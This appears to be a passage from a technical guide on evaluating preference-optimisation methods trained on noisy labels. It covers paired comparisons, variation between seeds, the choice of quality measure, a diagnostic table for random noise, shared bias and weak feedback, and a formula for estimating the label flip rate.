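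Testing both methods on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because difficult prompts then affect both scores. Only prompts on which one method wins and the other loses contribute to the gap. If these make up a share $d$ of the $n$ prompts, the standard error of a small gap is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=0.2$ and 2,000 prompts, the interval is ±2.0 points instead of ±3.1. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points would still take about 770,000 prompts.

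The simulations in the same paper show how much pairing can help. RW-DPO had an average error of 0.381, and the next best method had 0.385. Because every method was fitted to the same simulated datasets, the researchers could tell that this difference was at least 4.9 standard errors from zero. But a difference this small would rarely matter to a user.

Testing on more prompts does not remove the chance variation between training runs. In Cho and colleagues' main results, GAPO scored 3.6 points higher than SimPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Over three more seeds, GAPO averaged 34.5 and SimPO 31.4, a gap of 3.1 points. The gap between RW-DPO and PLC-DPO was 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 based on the variation between seeds.

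### Label accuracy and output quality

A model can order pairs well and still write poor responses, so a test should measure both pair accuracy and response quality. For RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, accuracy on clean pairs fell slightly while win rates rose. The choice of quality measure can also change which method ranks higher. After training on data with 20% added random flips, Dr. DPO beat SimPO on length-adjusted win rate (27.4% against 25.1%) but trailed it on raw win rate (23.3% against 24.6%). Before the test, an engineer should decide which measure fits her users, then report the others as well.

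### Telling noise, bias and weak feedback apart

The signs in the table can suggest what is wrong with a training run, but none is conclusive. The table's example of bias is a preference for long answers, but longer output may simply mean that the better answers in the data were longer.

| | Random noise | Shared bias | Weak feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Levels off early, then may rise as the model memorises wrong labels | High | Rises slowly, since the two items are similar |
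| Accuracy on held-out labels from the same source | Limited by the flip rate, and falls if the model memorises | High | Close to training accuracy |
| Accuracy on clean labels | Higher than on the held-out labels | Lower than on the held-out labels | About the same as on the held-out labels |
| Margins | Small on held-out pairs, but large on training pairs after memorisation | Large, including on pairs ordered wrongly | Small but mostly in the right direction |
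| Output length | No steady trend | Rises steadily | Little change unless most improvements add or remove text |
| More data from the same source | Helps | Makes the model more confident in the same mistakes | Helps, but slowly |
| Check | Ask the same annotators again and see how many answers change | Ask experts about pairs in which the shorter answer is better | Ask experts to compare the preferred items with the best they can find or write |

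The two test accuracies also give a rough estimate of the flip rate. If a model orders a share $A$ of clean pairs correctly but agrees with only a share $B$ of the held-out labels, and the errors are random, then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{A-B}{2A-1}$$

With $A=80\%$ and $B=68\%$, the flip rate is 20%. A negative result means that the model agrees with the ordinary labels more often than with the trusted ones. It may have learned the labellers' bias. Both test sets must contain similar pairs, because easier pairs in the trusted set would also raise $A$.
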